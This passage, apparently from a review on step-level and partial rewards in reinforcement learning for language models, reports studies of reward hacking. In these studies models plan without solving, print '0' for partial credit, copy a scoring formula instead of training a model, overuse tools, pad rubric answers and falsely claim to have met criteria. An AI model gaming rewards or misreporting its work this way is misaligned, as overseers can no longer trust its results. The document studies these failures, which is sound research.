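In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure with a reward model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. Planning steps scored well, while attempts at a solution often contained errors, so the language model learned to plan without solving anything. Cheng and colleagues blame the usual practice of crediting a step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. They propose crediting it with the lowest of those scores instead, and giving no credit or blame to steps after the worst one.

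Suppose a model writes two planning steps that score 1 each, a wrong calculation that scores −0.5 and a conclusion that scores −0.2.

| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1 | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| More planning | 1 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Conclusion | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum encourages the planning and discourages the attempt. The minimum discourages everything up to the mistake, and extra planning can't raise it.

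With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five sets of maths problems had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent. With the minimum, the best version of the model averaged 49.3 per cent, and the model learned about three times as fast as one rewarded only for correct answers.

Using the minimum step score also has a flaw, because it detects bad steps but not missing ones. In the runs that used step scores alone, the model eventually began to answer maths problems with "Thank you." or with nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model scored each step without information about whether another would follow. Checking the final answer on just a tenth of the problems made training more stable and raised the average to 53.3 per cent.

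A model can also exploit the way the software divides its work into steps. One version of Cheng and colleagues' method penalised answers with many steps, and the model learned to write one very long step. In *ExpRL* (2026), a model trained with step rewards and a penalty for length nearly stopped using the headings that marked its steps. Without that penalty, the number of headings stayed much more varied.

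### Progress as a change in the chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step should earn the change it makes to the chance of a correct answer:

$$A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) = Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h) - Q^{\mu}(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

Here $Q^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)$ is the chance that a second model $\mu$, called the *prover*, reaches the right answer if it takes over after step $h$. If a correct answer is worth 1 and any other answer is worth 0, this chance equals the expected value of the prover's answer, so progress is the difference between two expected values.

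Suppose the prover has a 30 per cent chance of success at the start. The first step raises it to 50 per cent, the second restates the question and leaves the chance unchanged, and the third raises it to 90 per cent. If the reward is the change in that chance, the steps earn 0.2, 0 and 0.4. Rewarding the chance itself would give them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the model could collect another 0.5 by restating the question again. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the chance of success under a strong prover, they got models that only rephrased the question.

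When a step is rewarded for progress, meaning how much it raises a prover's chance of reaching the right answer, the choice of prover matters. Using the model's own chances adds nothing, because ordinary training on outcomes already takes them into account. A very strong prover succeeds after any step and a very weak one fails after any step, so neither can show which steps help. Setlur and colleagues therefore looked for a prover in between, such as one that makes $K$ attempts and succeeds if any of them does. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. For example, if one step leaves a single attempt with a 10 per cent chance and another leaves it with 30 per cent, a prover that makes four attempts has about a 34 per cent chance after the first step and 76 per cent after the second, which widens the gap between them from 20 percentage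 points to about 42.

| Attempts | Chance after the first step | Chance after the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Four attempts separate the two steps best, and four also worked best when Setlur and colleagues used the scores to search for solutions. Models trained with rewards for progress were over 7 percentage points more accurate than models trained with outcome rewards, and they learned about six times as fast. The smaller of two provers worked better, even for the larger model.

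This gain is much bigger than the one from Clip and Delta, although the studies used different models. It also depends on forecasts that a program can test by having the prover finish the solution thousands of times. People judging unfinished work can't run that test, so they have to guess.

### Partial marks for programs

An outcome reward gives a nearly correct program the same score as one that doesn't run at all if both fail their tests. Engineers often add partial credit to separate the two, but this can go wrong even when the model isn't repeating a step in a loop to collect more reward.

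*Agnostics* (2025), a paper on a system for training models to write code in less common programming languages, tested a reward of 1 point for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran to the end but gave a wrong answer. The models often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed something like "0". In two runs, they solved 13.3 and 15.6 per cent of the test problems, compared with 24.8 per cent for a model trained without partial credit.

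Printing "0" was a sensible choice for a weak programmer because it always earns 0.2, while a serious attempt may crash and earn nothing. An attempt that passes with probability $p$ and crashes with probability $c$ earns $p + 0.2(1-p-c)$ on average, which is more than 0.2 only if $p$ is more than a quarter of $c$. A model that passes 5 per cent of the time and crashes 40 per cent of the time would average 0.16, less than it would earn by printing "0".

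More generous partial credit makes this worse. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 is divided among the tests. If we ignore programs that pass only some tests, and assume that programs that crash still have valid syntax, a serious attempt has a higher expected score than printing "0" only if it is more likely to pass than to crash.

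Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, kept the partial marks far below the reward for finishing. Their agent wrote programs that load data, train a model and submit predictions. A complete failure scored −10, and each stage the program completed added 0.1. A valid submission received its actual score, usually between −1 and 1. The marks therefore ranked failures by the number of stages completed, but an agent that completed all five without a valid submission would still get −9.5, far below the usual score for a valid one.

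The program printed a progress message after each stage. Yang and colleagues used a separate copy of the language model, which they did not train, to insert the commands for these messages. Otherwise the agent could have learned to print "loaded data" without loading any. On 12 data science competitions, the trained model beat a much larger untrained one by an average of 22 per cent.

Rewarding only the result would not have been safe either. In one of their tasks, the agent had to find the phrase that expressed a tweet's sentiment. When it was trained only on the final score, it copied the scoring formula into its program and searched for phrases that scored well, without training a model.

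### An agent that kept gathering evidence

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers. The agent could inspect frames, listen to audio and run editing tools, and one kind of task took it more than 60 turns on average. A language model scored every turn. The researchers compared training on outcome rewards alone with training on two mixtures of outcome rewards and turn scores. The turn scores kept the same weight throughout training in the first mixture, while in the second their weight fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

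| Training | Overall score | Score on the longest tasks | Runs that hit a limit before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% |
| Outcome plus turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% |
| Outcome plus turn scores, fading weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the agent made about three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes, and often ran out of turns or other resources before it delivered a trailer. Its turn scores kept rising as its results got worse. Looking closely at the footage was a good habit that had helped early in training, but the agent was still rewarded for it after learning to do it.

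Zhao and colleagues scored each turn relative to the same turn in other attempts at the task, so an average turn earned nothing. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiment, then, adding up positive scores can't fully explain the result. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent overused behaviour that the judge scored highly.

An animal trainer similarly phases out the reward for approaching the cupboard once the dog has learned to do it, but here the credit faded on a fixed schedule, whether or not the agent had mastered the step. The fading credit helped most on the longest tasks, where the untrained agent's good and bad turns were most mixed. On the three shorter kinds of task, outcome rewards alone did about as well.

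### Checklists

No program can check whether medical advice is good, so engineers often use a *rubric*, a list of criteria for the answer to a particular question. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. An answer can therefore earn most of the reward while missing what matters most.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model trained this way on medical questions. Its score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were four times as long, and in one, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters.

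The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as rewording alone changed it.

Their remedy is to group criteria that belong together and give credit only if an answer meets every criterion in the group. Suppose a rubric has five equal criteria: advise calling an ambulance, name the warning signs, recommend water, recommend rest, and suggest keeping notes. An answer that omits only the ambulance scores 0.8. If the first two criteria form one group and the other three another, the same answer scores 0.6, because naming the warning signs earns nothing without the advice to call an ambulance. Like Cheng and colleagues' minimum,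 this stops easy successes from making up for a serious failure.

The full method also lists mistakes that cancel a group's credit. It raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without lowering the rubric score, but the untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1. Shorter answers alone barely helped, so length was not the main cause.

Models that grade with rubrics can also be too generous. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined more than 53,000 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger models all rejected. In 36 per cent of them, the answer had met only part of the criterion. During training on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that was wrong rose from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with a stronger one. Even after training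 with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's.

Some models learn to say that they have met the rubric when they haven't. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that answers increasingly made this claim when the derivation the rubric asked for was missing. The researchers then required the judge to quote the text that satisfied each criterion about content. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) addresses padding by scoring each answer with a weighted harmonic mean of the share of criteria it meets and the share of its text that is needed. With equal weights, an answer that meets 90 per cent of the criteria but is 70 per cent padding would score 0.45.

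### Do human raters credit apparent progress?

In these experiments, people designed the partial marks and chose the criteria, but programs and language models assigned nearly all the credit. Cheng and colleagues' reward model is the main exception, since it learned from human labels. But the failure there came from how training added up the scores, and it would have occurred even if every label had been right.

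There is little direct evidence about how people who rate language models treat apparent progress or effort. Kim and colleagues claim that people imagine how an unfinished chain of reasoning will continue. This is plausible, but observing how trained models behave doesn't test it.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared ratings of finished answers to the same prompt, controlling for which model wrote them and where they appeared. Answers one standard deviation longer than average scored 5.6 rating points higher. The same difference in relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 more points, and in the use of lists and headings with 1.9 more. Raters may take length as a sign of effort, but longer answers may also contain more useful information, and the study did not vary length by itself.

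In studies of agents, people answer more precise questions. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, four people and a language model graded whole runs against a list of criteria. The model disagreed with the people on 148 criteria. It was more lenient on 79 and stricter on 69, so neither was clearly more generous. When the model judged one screenshot at a time, a criterion counted as met if any screenshot showed evidence for it, which can give too much credit for partial progress. The people could only pass or fail each criterion, so their grades don't show how much credit they would have given for coming close.

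*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) evaluates agents that use a computer. For each step, annotators record separately which part of the task the step was aimed at, whether it was a feasible attempt, whether it advanced that part and whether it completed that part. An engineer who trained an agent on these records could reward completing a part without also rewarding progress towards it, which would not be possible with a single overall rating.
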